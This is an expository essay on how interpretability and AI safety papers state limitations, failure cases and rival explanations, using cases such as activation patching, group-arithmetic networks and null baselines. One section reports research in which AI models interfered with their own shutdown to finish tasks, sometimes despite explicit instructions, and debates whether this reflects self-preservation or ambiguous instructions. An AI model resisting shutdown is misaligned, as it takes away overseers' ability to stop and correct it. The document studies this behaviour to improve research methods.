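# Stating limitations and alternative explanations in interpretability and AI safety papers

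## What authors are asked to disclose, and who asks for it

The conclusions of an empirical AI paper always go somewhat beyond what its authors observed. Scientists have long expected one another to be open about this by saying how far the evidence supports the claim, which cases went against it, and what else could have produced the same results. In AI safety research, and especially in interpretability, which studies the inside of AI models, this expectation is now fairly definite. A machine learning journal added it to the form its referees used, and a leading researcher in the field has included it in advice for authors and in criteria for choosing students.

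### The basic terms

Suppose a researcher studies a small language model and finds one unit that becomes active when the text is about medicine. When the researcher switches the unit off, the model's answers to medical questions get worse, so the researcher concludes that the unit stores the model's medical knowledge.

A *limitation* is a fact about a study that narrows or weakens what its results show. Here the researcher tried one model and asked questions only in English, so the result may not hold for other models or languages. A *failure case* is an instance in which the method or the proposed explanation did not work. If the unit did not activate on thirty of two hundred medical questions, those thirty are failure cases. A *rival explanation* (many authors write "alternative explanation" or "alternative hypothesis") is another account of what is happening that, if true, would produce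 the same results. Perhaps the unit responds to long words of Latin origin, which are common in medical writing, and the answers got worse because the model could no longer process those words. *Overclaiming* means stating a conclusion more strongly or more broadly than the evidence allows. The researcher would be overclaiming with the title "Language models keep medical knowledge in single units".

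A limitation narrows a claim, but a rival explanation, if correct, makes it false. Suppose a paper tests one model on two hundred questions and concludes that a unit detects medical content. If the result holds only in English, the claim is still true for English questions. If the unit actually detects Latin words, the claim is false even for the model and questions in the study. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because ten thousand medical questions would also be full of Latin words.

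The example belongs to *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of how a trained neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the work as reverse engineering what a network has learned into algorithms and concepts that a person can understand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review by researchers from many of the field's groups, says the aim is to understand the mechanisms that underlie a network's capabilities. Researchers study the network's weights, which training has fixed, and its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. A *circuit* is a subset of a network's parts that researchers credit with one particular behaviour. A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites a network's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large learned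 list. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something a person could name.

### Why a plausible story is not enough

Researchers look inside models because behaviour alone doesn't show enough about how they work. Training produces a model that performs well, but it can be very hard to tell which algorithm the model has learned. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, makes this point in *AI Interpretability*, a page from the training programme MATS. He also gives the case that worries safety researchers most, in which a helpful model may look the same from outside as one that acts helpful until it can take power.

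Researchers face the same difficulty when they study a network's internals. Two accounts of the internals can fit the same activations, just as two algorithms can fit the same behaviour. A large network also has so many parts that someone who searches long enough will find a few that match an appealing explanation. Checking the explanation is much harder, because researchers usually have no correct account of the network's computation to compare it with.

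The position paper *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* set out this problem in 2020. It argues that interpretability researchers too often assume, without checking, that a method faithfully represents meaningful properties of the model and that the individual examples in a paper faithfully represent the phenomenon they illustrate. With the medical unit, the researcher would be assuming that switching the unit off reveals what it is for, and that the dozen passages printed in the paper are typical of the text that activates it. The paper also lists obstacles to better work, including a shortage of concrete, falsifiable hypotheses and the "seductive allure" of visualization, where a striking picture of what a unit responds to can persuade people before anyone has tested it.

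Some of this was still true in May 2025, when Nanda complained in *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* that mechanistic interpretability researchers, who do need qualitative evidence, tend to neglect rigorous quantitative comparison with strong alternatives. He also describes a mistake of his own from a project on a toy model. Before the team had its key experimental evidence, he used representation theory (the branch of mathematics that describes symmetries with matrices) to work out the algorithm he thought the network would learn, and he felt very confident. Follow-up work found that the network was doing something else that also involved representation theory.

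This is a single anecdote, but the conditions were close to the best an interpretability researcher can hope for. The model was a toy, and the hypothesis was mathematically precise and came before the main evidence. Even so, a rival explanation from the same family turned out to be right. An author who studies a far larger model and interprets the results only after seeing them has more reason to tell readers what else might explain them.

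### Feynman's principle and the *Distill* worksheet

The general duty to disclose limitations is older than the field. Its best-known statement comes from the physicist Richard Feynman, who described scientific integrity as "utter honesty" and "a kind of leaning over backwards". Physics Today's *Scientific integrity* (2009) quotes the passage. Feynman wanted experimenters to report everything that might make a result invalid, including "other causes that could possibly explain your results". He included causes they had already eliminated by another experiment, so that readers could judge whether the elimination worked.

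*Distill*, an online machine learning journal, used Feynman's phrase as the epigraph for part of its refereeing form. Nielsen (2017), in *Distill*, announced the journal's launch on 20 March 2017 and described it as interactive and visual, with articles that would ideally combine explanation, code, data and graphics that readers could manipulate. The journal stayed small, with twelve papers published by August 2018, though more than a million people had visited it (Distill, 2018). It was also directly connected to mechanistic interpretability through a thread of articles that worked towards understanding one well-known network in very fine detail.

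Distill's editors judged whether an article advanced the research community's dialogue, communicated outstandingly well, and had scientific integrity. For integrity, authors had to be transparent about weaknesses and make sure that the high-level description of their work matched the results. The second requirement effectively prohibited overclaiming, since a paper's title and abstract can mislead even when every number it reports is correct.

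Distill turned these standards into a worksheet for referees. The section "Scientific Correctness & Integrity" opens with Feynman's words on "leaning over backwards", followed by five questions, each scored from 1 to 5.

| What the reviewer scores | Guidance with the question |
|---|---|
| Whether the article supports its claims well | Look at the design of the experiments and whether the authors interpret them fairly; conjecture is welcome if the authors present it as conjecture |
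| Whether the article critically evaluates its limitations | Consider how easily a lay person would understand them |
| How easy it would be to replicate or falsify the results | Precise explanation, interactive diagrams, notebooks and open source code all help |
| Whether the article cites relevant work | A narrow scope is fine, as long as it is clear |
| Whether the article shows strong intellectual honesty and "scientific hygiene" overall | Consider all factors together |

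Authors have to do more than list limitations to meet the "Critically evaluates" part of the limitations question, because they also have to work out how much each one matters. The remark about lay readers means that non-specialists should be able to understand what they write.

The worksheet covers fair interpretation and limitations but not alternative explanations, and the epigraph stops just before the sentence in which Feynman brings up other causes. The medical-unit paper could state that it studied one model in one language, explain in plain words why that matters, release the code and cite all the right papers. It would then deserve good marks on most of the five questions, even if it never mentioned the Latin words. An alert referee could raise them under "interpreted fairly", or could ask what result would falsify the claim. But then the rival explanation is discussed only if the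 referee happens to think of it, and the referee knows the experiments less well than the author does.

*Distill* did give outsiders ways to raise such points. Its editors ran peer review through GitHub's issue tracker and made each article's repository public on publication, so anyone could read the exchange between referees and authors. Readers could still raise concerns after that, and the editors reserved the right to display significant ones in the article's margin if the author didn't address them.

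On 2 July 2021 the editors of *Distill* announced a one-year hiatus that they might extend indefinitely, and the journal no longer accepts submissions. Distill (2021) explained that the editors were volunteers who had often spent fifty hours or more improving a single early article, and that they were burning out. They found it hard to mentor authors whom they might then have to reject. They also no longer believed that a journal was the best way to support this kind of work, and they were unsure how effective peer review is at catching errors. These reasons had little to do with the journal's standards of integrity. For most papers, the editors recommended self-publication after authors had sought informal comments from colleagues.

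That arrangement has advantages (the editors thought informal review was faster and more constructive), but no referee has to fill in a review form. Whether a self-published paper states its weak points therefore depends on the author and whoever the author asks to review it. Authors can still score their own drafts with the worksheet, as *Distill* had encouraged, but a low score won't delay publication.

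### Nanda's advice to authors

Without such a referee, authors need their own reasons to disclose, and Nanda's 2025 post gives some. Its motto on this subject is "Inform, not persuade". The post draws on Nanda's experience supervising more than twenty papers, mostly in mechanistic interpretability, and Nanda describes it as personal opinion aimed more at finding the truth than at getting into conferences.

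The main reason to disclose limitations is that a paper adds to what people know only if they come away with calibrated beliefs, meaning that their confidence matches the strength of the evidence. Someone who learns that the medical unit did not activate on thirty of two hundred questions will hold a weaker but more accurate belief about it. But by Nanda's own account, many people read an abstract, few read the whole paper, and hardly anyone remembers more than a few sentences, so a limitation that appears only near the end will calibrate only a small part of the audience.

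Readers may also miss a problem that the authors don't disclose, because the authors know far more about their own work than anyone else does. In the running example, a reader sees one unit that behaved as predicted, but only the researcher knows whether four others looked just as promising and did nothing when switched off.

Nanda's last reason for stating limitations is that it serves the author's interest. Many people try to make their work sound as exciting as possible, which he thinks is a mistake because the competent researchers whose opinions matter most can see through it. He has a much higher opinion of work that acknowledges its limitations up front. This is one influential reader's view, and Nanda adds that he does not know whether acknowledging limitations makes a paper easier or harder to publish.

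Earning the respect of experts is also the weakest of the three reasons for full disclosure. An author who cared only about that would have to admit the flaws that experts are likely to spot, but could stay silent about the rest. Readers depend most on the author to disclose the flaws that no outsider would spot. The author should disclose those because readers need to know about them and only the author can tell them, which would be true even if hype impressed experts.

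Nanda expects more from authors who make bolder claims. When he meets a bold claim, he starts by strongly presuming it is false and looks for holes. He generally moves on if he finds one that the authors have not checked, but if they anticipated the objection and have good evidence against it, the paper can be "incredibly exciting". He wants authors to admit the problems they notice and also to design and run new experiments to test for them.

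Unlike the *Distill* worksheet, the post directly addresses alternative explanations. Nanda advises authors to ask how confident they are that they haven't missed one, think hard about it, and get other people's views. He accepts that this search has no natural end, and that after a reasonable effort an author may have to move on knowing they may have missed one.

### A criterion for choosing students

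Nanda is a mentor at MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, and he applies the same standard to applicants before they have published anything. As of September 2025, the programme's page lists scepticism among the skills he looks for, because interpretability is hard and "it is easy to trick yourself". Applicants can show it by clearly discussing the limitations of their evidence and alternative hypotheses. Nanda adds that an application with a small but rigorous claim is much better than one with a fascinating claim that is bold and wildly overconfident.

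The criterion lists together the two things that the *Distill* worksheet treated unequally. Beginners can meet it too, since Nanda requires no previous research experience and anyone who has run a modest experiment can say what else might explain the result. Applicants also don't need to have started with a hypothesis. Nanda is content for them to try many things and interpret the results afterwards, as long as they reason transparently about what they believe and why.

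Scepticism is one of several skills on Nanda's list, which also includes practicality and creativity, and he is also interested in candidates who excel at only one of them. The criterion is not a rule across MATS either. Lee Sharkey, another interpretability mentor on the programme's page, looks for scientific thinking, mathematics, engineering, knowledge of safety research and conscientiousness, but does not separately mention limitations or rival hypotheses.

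## Finding and testing rival explanations before writing

The best time to look for rival explanations is before writing, while there is still time to run another experiment. Most of the steps below come from Nanda's *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, and the fifth comes from work on false discoveries in interpretability.

1. Reduce the project to between one and three specific claims.
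2. For each claim, ask how the evidence could be true and the claim false.
3. Write down every rival explanation this turns up.
4. Find an experiment on which the rivals predict different results, and run it.
5. Run the same method on a null baseline, where there should be nothing to find.
6. Record which analyses came before the claim and which came after.
7. Ask people outside the project what else could explain the results.

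### From a claim to a list of rivals

The first step matters because a vague claim has no definite rival explanations. For example, "This unit is involved in medicine" is compatible with almost anything, whereas "This model answers medical questions worse without this unit because the unit detects medical content" can be wrong in several specific ways. Nanda also suggests fitting the type of claim to the evidence. A claim that something happens at least once needs one trustworthy example, while a claim that it happens generally needs many.

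For the second step, Nanda asks, "Could the evidence be true but the claim false?" The medical unit may respond to Latin words rather than medical content. Alternatively, switching off any very active unit may damage the model's answers on every difficult subject. Or the researcher may have looked through fifty thousand units and found one that matched medical text by chance. These explanations concern what the unit responds to, what the intervention did, and how the researcher chose the unit. Checking each part of the work in turn is a practical way to find more.

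Even a tiny network can have very many rival explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. They then tested whether the network's internal states tracked the steps of two different algorithms for XOR. Both algorithms got a perfect score, and together they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

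A circuit that reproduces the behaviour perfectly may be one of dozens that do. Researchers can't enumerate the alternatives in a large model, but there is no reason to expect fewer of them. Méloux and colleagues allow that someone who only wants to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation. But an author who claims "this is how the model does it" needs one, or at least evidence against the obvious competitors.

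### Activation patching and a misleading success

The usual way to test a claim about a network's internals is *activation patching*. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher runs the first sentence and saves one component's activations, then runs the second sentence with that component's activations replaced by the saved ones. If the model now answers "Paris", the component seems to matter for recalling where landmarks are.

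Researchers often want to patch less than a whole component. They choose a direction in activation space, written as a unit vector **v**, and replace only the part of the activations that lies along it. If *a* is the activation vector in the run being changed and *b* is the one from the other run, the patched vector is *a* + (**v**·*b* − **v**·*a*)**v**.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can mislead, using a network small enough to work through by hand. The network takes a number *x*, computes three hidden values (h1, h2, h3) = (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs 2h2 + h3, which always equals *x*. The output doesn't depend on h1, and h2 is always zero, so *x* reaches the output only through h3.

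We now patch a run with *x* = −1, whose hidden values are (−1, 0, −1), using values from a run with *x* = 1, whose hidden values are (1, 0, 1). We test the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes h1 and h2 and leaves out h3. The two runs have projections of −1/√2 and 1/√2 on this direction. Multiplying the difference, √2, by the direction gives (1, 1, 0). Adding that to the first run's hidden values gives (0, 1, −1), and the output is 2 × 1 − 1 = 1.

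| Direction patched | Hidden values afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| h1 alone | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| h2 alone | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| h3 alone | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h1 and h2 together | (0, 1, −1) | 1 |

The last patch changes the output to 1, exactly as the patch on h3 does, so a researcher who tried only the last patch would wrongly conclude that the network keeps *x* in h1 and h2. In fact, h1 differed between the runs, and the patch converted that difference into a value of h2 that no ordinary input produces. The second and third rows reveal the error, because neither half of the direction has any effect alone.

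The same thing can happen in a real language model. Given a prompt like "When Mary and John went shopping, John gave some milk to", GPT-2 Small uses the order of the two names to predict "Mary". Makelov and colleagues searched one layer for a direction that would make the model behave as if the names were in the other order. Patching the best direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name. But patching the entire layer slightly increased that preference, which is hard to explain if the layer stores the order. When they removed the part of the direction that could not affect anything later in the network, the effect fell to 13.5%. They also found a direction elsewhere in the model, where earlier work had led them to expect the information, and it kept nearly all of its effect under the same check.

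Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, agreed that this was useful but disputed almost all the rest. They think such directions reflect how networks spread information over many units, and they reject the word "illusion". They also thought the GPT-2 result was too weak to need explaining, because the patch changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, and they were used to seeing around 85% for directions they took seriously. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components share this job, so one that shifts half the preference is important even if it rarely changes the answer by itself.

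Their sharpest objection is that h3 would also fail the stripping check. By their arithmetic, h3 keeps only 20% of its effect once the part that cannot reach the output is removed, while the misleading direction keeps 40%, so the check ranks the two in the wrong order. But the 20% depends on leaving the stripped direction shorter than length 1. If both stripped directions are rescaled to length 1, they keep their full effect, because this network has only one output and stripping reduces any direction to the same line. Either way, the check can't identify which direction is misleading. Makelov and colleagues had themselves called the distinctions in the toy network artificial, since a different choice of axes would swap the directions' roles. The toy network therefore shows that a successful patch can have more than one explanation, but calling one of them an illusion requires evidence from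 real models, where a researcher can compare a direction with the whole layer and with what else is known about the circuit.

### Two explanations of group arithmetic

The best-documented case of rival explanations in the field concerns networks with a single hidden layer that combine permutations. A permutation is a way of reordering a row of items. Five items have 120 permutations, and applying two in succession always has the same effect as applying a single one of the 120. Mathematicians call a collection that combines in this way a group. The network receives two permutations and has to output the equivalent single permutation.

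Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network turns each permutation into a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and compares the product with each of the 120 possible answers. Representation theory guarantees that this works. They had four lines of evidence. The scores predicted by the algorithm accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores for the answers. The input and output weights looked like tables of the right matrices, and the hidden layer seemed to contain the product. Finally, removing the parts the algorithm needed ruined performance, while removing the rest did no harm.

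Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task and came to a different conclusion. They noticed that each hidden neuron received almost the same input for every permutation within certain blocks, called cosets, such as all the permutations that put item 5 first. In their account, when a neuron fires, it rules out one coset for the answer, and enough neurons together rule out everything except the right permutation, so the network doesn't need to multiply any matrices.

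They then checked each piece of earlier evidence against both explanations, which is a good way to compare them. The removal experiments fitted both, and so did the correlation in the scores, because they proved that counting shared blocks produces the same correlation. They could not find the matrix tables or the matrix product, except in a trivial case that records only whether a permutation is odd or even. They also looked for results that only their account predicted. If neurons detect blocks, a negative input is as informative as a positive one, and the network loses that information when it sets negative values to zero. When they replaced that step with the absolute value, the network's error went down.

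Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (a different Wu from the one in the patching dispute), found that the second explanation was incomplete too. Both earlier papers had described individual neurons correctly, and every network examined had both properties, but neither paper had worked out how the neurons combine. The new account explains this with a more specific structure from which both earlier observations follow. It also explains why networks in the first paper learned one kind of matrix far more often than another of the same size. The smallest complete circuit takes 25 neurons for the common kind and 100 for the rare one.

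To test the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned each into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a given network. Trying all 14,400 pairs of permutations gives the accuracy, but someone who understands the network should be able to take shortcuts. On 100 trained networks, the new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, in about a third of the time needed to try every pair. The coset explanation guaranteed nothing for any network. The new explanation's guarantee was useless for about half the networks, and many of those turned out on inspection not to work in the way it described, so Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of their networks.

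Wu and colleagues note that a failed guarantee doesn't necessarily refute an informal explanation, because turning the explanation into a program involves choices, and a poor choice could make a good explanation fail. They also repeated a series of interventions that Stander and colleagues had designed to break the network in ways the coset account predicted. The original results had matched those predictions, but Wu and colleagues got the same results on a network for which the account could not be true. The interventions could have refuted the account, but passing them was weak support, because a network that worked differently also passed. An author can discover this weakness only by running the test on a case where the claim is known to be false.

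### Null baselines

A null baseline tests a whole method by applying it where there should be nothing to find. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time, which made many comparisons without correcting for their number, found that parts of the salmon's brain seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem. It cites convincing results that researchers, including some of the paper's own team, obtained from networks with random weights, using methods that include sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and maps of which inputs matter. It adds an example in which an untrained copy of the language model BERT, with random weights, processed 300 film-review sentences. Several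 patterns in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier could predict this from the activations better than chance.

A random network scrambles its input but doesn't destroy the information in it, so a classifier can still detect which words were in the review. The proposed remedy is to run the same method on many randomised copies of the network and compare their scores with the real network's. If *B* is the number of copies and *k* of them score at least as well as the real network, the p-value is (1 + *k*)/(1 + *B*).

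Méloux and colleagues tried this on three tasks with 20 randomised copies each. For film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT easily beat guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers were distinguishable. For the third task, predicting a place's location from its name, they randomised the processing layers but kept the trained word vectors. This tested only whether the later layers add anything to what the word vectors already contain, and the final layers did.

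With only twenty copies, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, even if none of them matches the real network. Nanda recommends scepticism about exploratory results with p-values above 0.001, and reaching that threshold would take about a thousand copies. That is easy for a small classifier but takes a lot of compute for a method that needs days to run.

The paper itself calls passing this test "a very low bar". A random network might well contain units that seem to prefer medical text, so a researcher studying the medical unit should find out how strong that preference gets by chance. But if training has produced a unit that detects Latin words, its preference for medical text will be stronger than in any random network, and the claim about medicine will still be false. The researcher also needs an experiment that separates the medical explanation from the Latin one, such as testing the unit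 on botanical descriptions full of Latin and on medical advice in short everyday words.

### Controls in research on scheming and shutdown

Safety researchers who study behaviour have the same problem when they explain a model's actions by what it wanted. *Lessons from a Chimp*, published in 2025 by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, compares research on "scheming", in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. The ape researchers relied heavily on anecdotes and were quick to credit the animals with human abilities. The paper argues that many studies of scheming share these faults and often lack a clear hypothesis or a control condition. A control here would be a version of the same situation in which a scheming model and a confused one should behave differently.

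A dispute from the same summer shows how such a control can help separate two explanations. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI agents, had reported that some models interfered with a shutdown that would have stopped them from finishing a set of simple problems. Many people took this as a sign of self-preservation. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind proposed a more ordinary explanation. The models had instructions both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and they may have treated the first as more important. If the instructions state clearly that allowing the shutdown comes first, a model that had misjudged the priority should comply, while a model acting to preserve itself would have no new reason to. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda made this change, Google's Gemini 2.5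 Pro and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini stopped resisting the shutdown.

Palisade responded in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) by testing more variations of the instructions. Clearer and more emphatic wording changed how often models resisted, as the ambiguity explanation predicts. But some models continued to interfere even when the instructions explicitly told them not to, up to 97% of the time. Wording that suggested the model's own survival was at stake also affected how often models resisted.

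Ambiguity therefore explains some of the behaviour but probably not all of it. The rest isn't necessarily self-preservation, because a model trained very hard to finish tasks might override a clear instruction even if it had no drive to preserve itself. Testing this would require a case in which resisting shutdown does not help with the task. Both sides made more progress by changing the instructions and measuring again than anyone had by arguing over a single striking transcript.

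### Keeping records and asking outsiders

Nanda advises authors to keep track of which results they predicted and which they interpreted afterwards, because an explanation made up after the fact can be fitted to almost any result. But his own mistake involved a prediction. He had worked out the matrix account of group arithmetic in advance, and the correlation it predicted appeared, but the coset account predicts the same correlation. He concludes that even a complex prediction can come true for the wrong reasons, so it helps to record next to each prediction which rivals on the list predict the same result. If they all do, the result is little evidence for any one of them, even if the author wrote the prediction down in advance.

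Authors also struggle to think of rivals to an idea they have spent months on. A second team found the coset account, and a third found what the first two had missed. Stander and colleagues, the second team, thank two members of the first team, Chughtai for discussions throughout the project and Nanda for telling them to "not hold back for fear of offending [him]". Few critics get such encouragement, so authors who want honest objections may have to ask for them as directly as Nanda did.

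Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that the field should not depend on such goodwill. They point out that both conflicting papers had passed peer review, and propose a public platform where researchers could post criticisms, failed replications and partial results about a paper at any time. Useful points would gradually become shared guidelines, such as running null baselines and reporting on randomly chosen examples. Researchers using the platform would raise rival explanations only after publication, when the author may already have built further work on the claim. A colleague who reads a one-page list of claims and experiments can raise the same objections months earlier.

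## Writing limitations that a reader can use

Authors usually start writing with mixed results from their search for rival explanations. Some rivals failed a test, others could not be tested, and the claim held in most cases but not all. Readers can use these results only if the paper explains how each one affects the claim.

### Fitting the claim to the evidence

The simplest way to disclose a limitation is to include it in the claim. If the researcher tested the medical unit only in English and says so in the title, readers won't assume that the result covers French.

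*Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* distinguishes five kinds of claim. The table shows each kind applied to the medical unit and roughly what evidence it would need.

| Kind of claim | Possible wording | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Existence proof | "At least one unit in this model responds to medical content" | One trustworthy example |
| Systematic | "Language models generally have units that respond to medical content" | Many models, with examples chosen at random |
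| Hedged | "There is suggestive evidence that this unit responds to medical content" | Results that favour the claim but leave a serious rival |
| Narrow | "On English exam questions, this unit detects medical content better than a word list does" | A fair comparison in that one setting |
| Guarantee | "This unit never activates on non-medical text" | A proof, or a check of every possible input |

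Nanda includes guarantees only for the sake of completeness, because he has never seen a convincing one in deep learning. The group-arithmetic programs came close, but each guaranteed only a minimum accuracy for one small network.

Authors often hedge a claim when they should narrow it. Hedging lowers their stated confidence without reducing the number of cases the claim covers. For example, "Our results suggest that language models store medical knowledge in single units" is tentative, but it still covers every language model. An experiment on one model gives very little support to a claim that broad, even a tentative one.

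Some verbs also imply more about causes than others. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. If a classifier can predict refusals from a layer's activations, the author may write that refusal is "decodable" from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the author may also write that intervening there affects refusal on the prompts tested. Even then, the author hasn't shown that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). By the same standard, the researcher can write that switching off the medical unit lowers the model's medical scores, but not that the unit stores medical knowledge.

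### What to disclose

A limitation is useful if it changes what a reader would conclude or do. Here is an invented one that doesn't:

> Our study has some limitations. We tested a limited number of models and questions, so our results may not generalise.

The same invented study could have reported this instead:

> We tested one model on 200 medical questions in English. The unit did not activate on 30 of them, and 22 of those were about mental health, so it should not be used to detect medical text in general. We did not test it on Latin words outside medicine. If it responds to those too, our main claim is wrong.

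Readers can learn from the specific version which use to avoid and which experiment could overturn the claim, whereas the vague version would fit almost any machine learning paper.

Describing a study's scope well requires guessing how readers will overextend the result. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) does this for a surprising finding from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although the developers believed afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%.

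An appendix lists six claims for which the trial provides no evidence. The first two are that AI fails to speed up most developers and that it fails to speed up people in other fields. The next three are that developers in the same setting would get no benefit from future systems, from better use of existing ones, or from much more practice. The last is that these sixteen developers gain nothing from AI on any task, though some of them seem to have been faster with it. Readers can still conclude that early-2025 tools slowed this group down on average, but the trial alone is not enough to predict what later tools will do.

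Readers can use a reported failure rate to judge how often a method is likely to work. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the features that influence a model's answer to one prompt and how those features affect one another. They estimate that the graphs provided "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is a rough personal judgement, but it gives anyone adopting the method reason to expect unsatisfying results on most prompts.

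The failure rate matters even more when a safety check finds nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that a method exposes a dangerous mechanism in a quarter of the models that have one and never gives a false alarm. If 10% of models have such a mechanism, a clean result lowers the probability that a particular model has one only from 10% to about 7.7% (0.075/0.975). Lindsey and colleagues similarly say of attribution graphs that a failure to find problems could provide only very modest evidence that a model is safe, because there is a significant chance that the method missed something.

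A paper that reports a success rate should also report a false-alarm rate. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Claude models can notice changes to their own activations. The experiment added a pattern representing a concept, such as "dust", to the model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept in about 20% of trials. A model that tended to answer yes might also have named the concept, because the injected pattern pushes it to talk about that concept. But in 100 trials with nothing injected, the production models never claimed to detect an injected thought.

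The 20% comes from the best layer and injection strength that Lindsey found, so it is closer to a maximum than to a typical rate. A model with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would still produce no false alarms in 100 trials about 5% of the time.

Authors should also say how they chose their examples. Lindsey labels one set of striking transcripts as cherry-picked, and explains that this applies to the prompts and injection strengths but not to the model's answers. Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies existence proofs and "a biased sample". In one, the model settles on a rhyme before it writes the line, but they report finding signs of this in only about half the poems they examined. Readers can conclude from chosen examples that something happens, but not how often. Nanda recommends also printing randomly selected examples to give a fairer picture.

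If an author tested a rival explanation, the explanation and the result of the test belong in the paper. Lindsey considered whether the injected pattern simply makes the model say yes, and found that the same patterns did not increase yes answers to unrelated questions whose answer was normally no. The model might also have claimed to detect a thought because this let it mention the concept. Lindsey therefore invited it to name any concept it liked if it detected nothing, and the detection rate barely changed, at 18% of 50 trials.

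A paper should also include rival explanations that its author couldn't rule out, even if they seem minor. In the first version of the developer study, published in July 2025, Becker and colleagues sorted 20 possible explanations for the slowdown by the evidence for each. In a later version, they added one more, that developers who rely heavily on AI may have been less likely to take part, and placed it among ten with an unclear effect.

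That explanation became the main problem in a follow-up study, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers. METR (2026) reports that more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. With AI allowed, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for developers from the original study and 4% less for new recruits, but both estimates were compatible with no effect.

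METR called these data an unreliable signal and explained that the missing people and tasks were probably the ones AI would have helped most, so the estimates probably understate the true speedup. Readers therefore know which way the estimates are likely to be wrong, which is much more useful than a bare warning about "selection effects". Treating the estimates as a lower bound still requires some judgement, because developers who ran AI agents while working on something else had trouble reporting their time, which could bias the results in either direction.

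### Metrics and identification assumptions

Untested assumptions are often the hardest limitations to notice because they come with a standard method and most people in the field make them. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that mechanistic interpretability papers should state these assumptions whenever they make causal claims. They distinguish a *validation metric*, which measures what changed when the researcher intervened, from an *identification assumption*, which must hold for that change to support the causal claim.

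For the medical unit, the validation metric is the drop in the model's medical scores when the researcher switches the unit off. One identification assumption is that switching it off doesn't disturb other parts of the model that medical answers depend on. Even a large drop would not test this assumption, since a more disruptive intervention could produce a larger drop. Lin and Liu identify similar gaps in four common methods.

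| Method | What authors usually report | What the causal claim also assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | How much the patch changes the output | The patch does not work through some other pathway, and the circuit includes every part that matters |
| Steering with a sparse autoencoder feature | How behaviour changes when the researcher activates the feature | The learned features are the model's own units and do not divide into smaller ones |
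| Causal abstraction, which matches a network's internals to a simple causal model | How well the two match | The match is real and not a product of the search for one |
| Probing with ablation, which locates a concept and removes it | How behaviour changes afterwards | The concept is in one place, and the researcher removed all of it |

These assumptions can fail. The patching dispute concerned one such failure, and Lin and Liu cite another from work on sparse autoencoders. Leask and colleagues trained autoencoders of different sizes on the same model and found that about a third of the features in a larger one were missing from a smaller one. If the features found depend on the autoencoder's size, a researcher can't assume that they are the ones the model uses.

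Lin and Liu propose a five-step disclosure protocol, adapted from economics, where authors who claim a causal effect are expected to state what the claim depends on:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is about causes or only about association.
2. If it is causal, name the strategy that supports it, such as activation patching.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
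4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusions would change if it were false, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions change if the key assumptions fail.

They apply the protocol to a well-known circuit that Wang and colleagues reported in 2023, the part of GPT-2 Small that completes sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John with the right name. Under the protocol, the abstract would make a causal claim, name activation patching as the support for it, and say that the claim assumes the circuit is complete and other pathways don't interfere. The main text would list these two assumptions, which the authors would test, and a third, that the difference between the model's scores for the two names captures the behaviour of interest.

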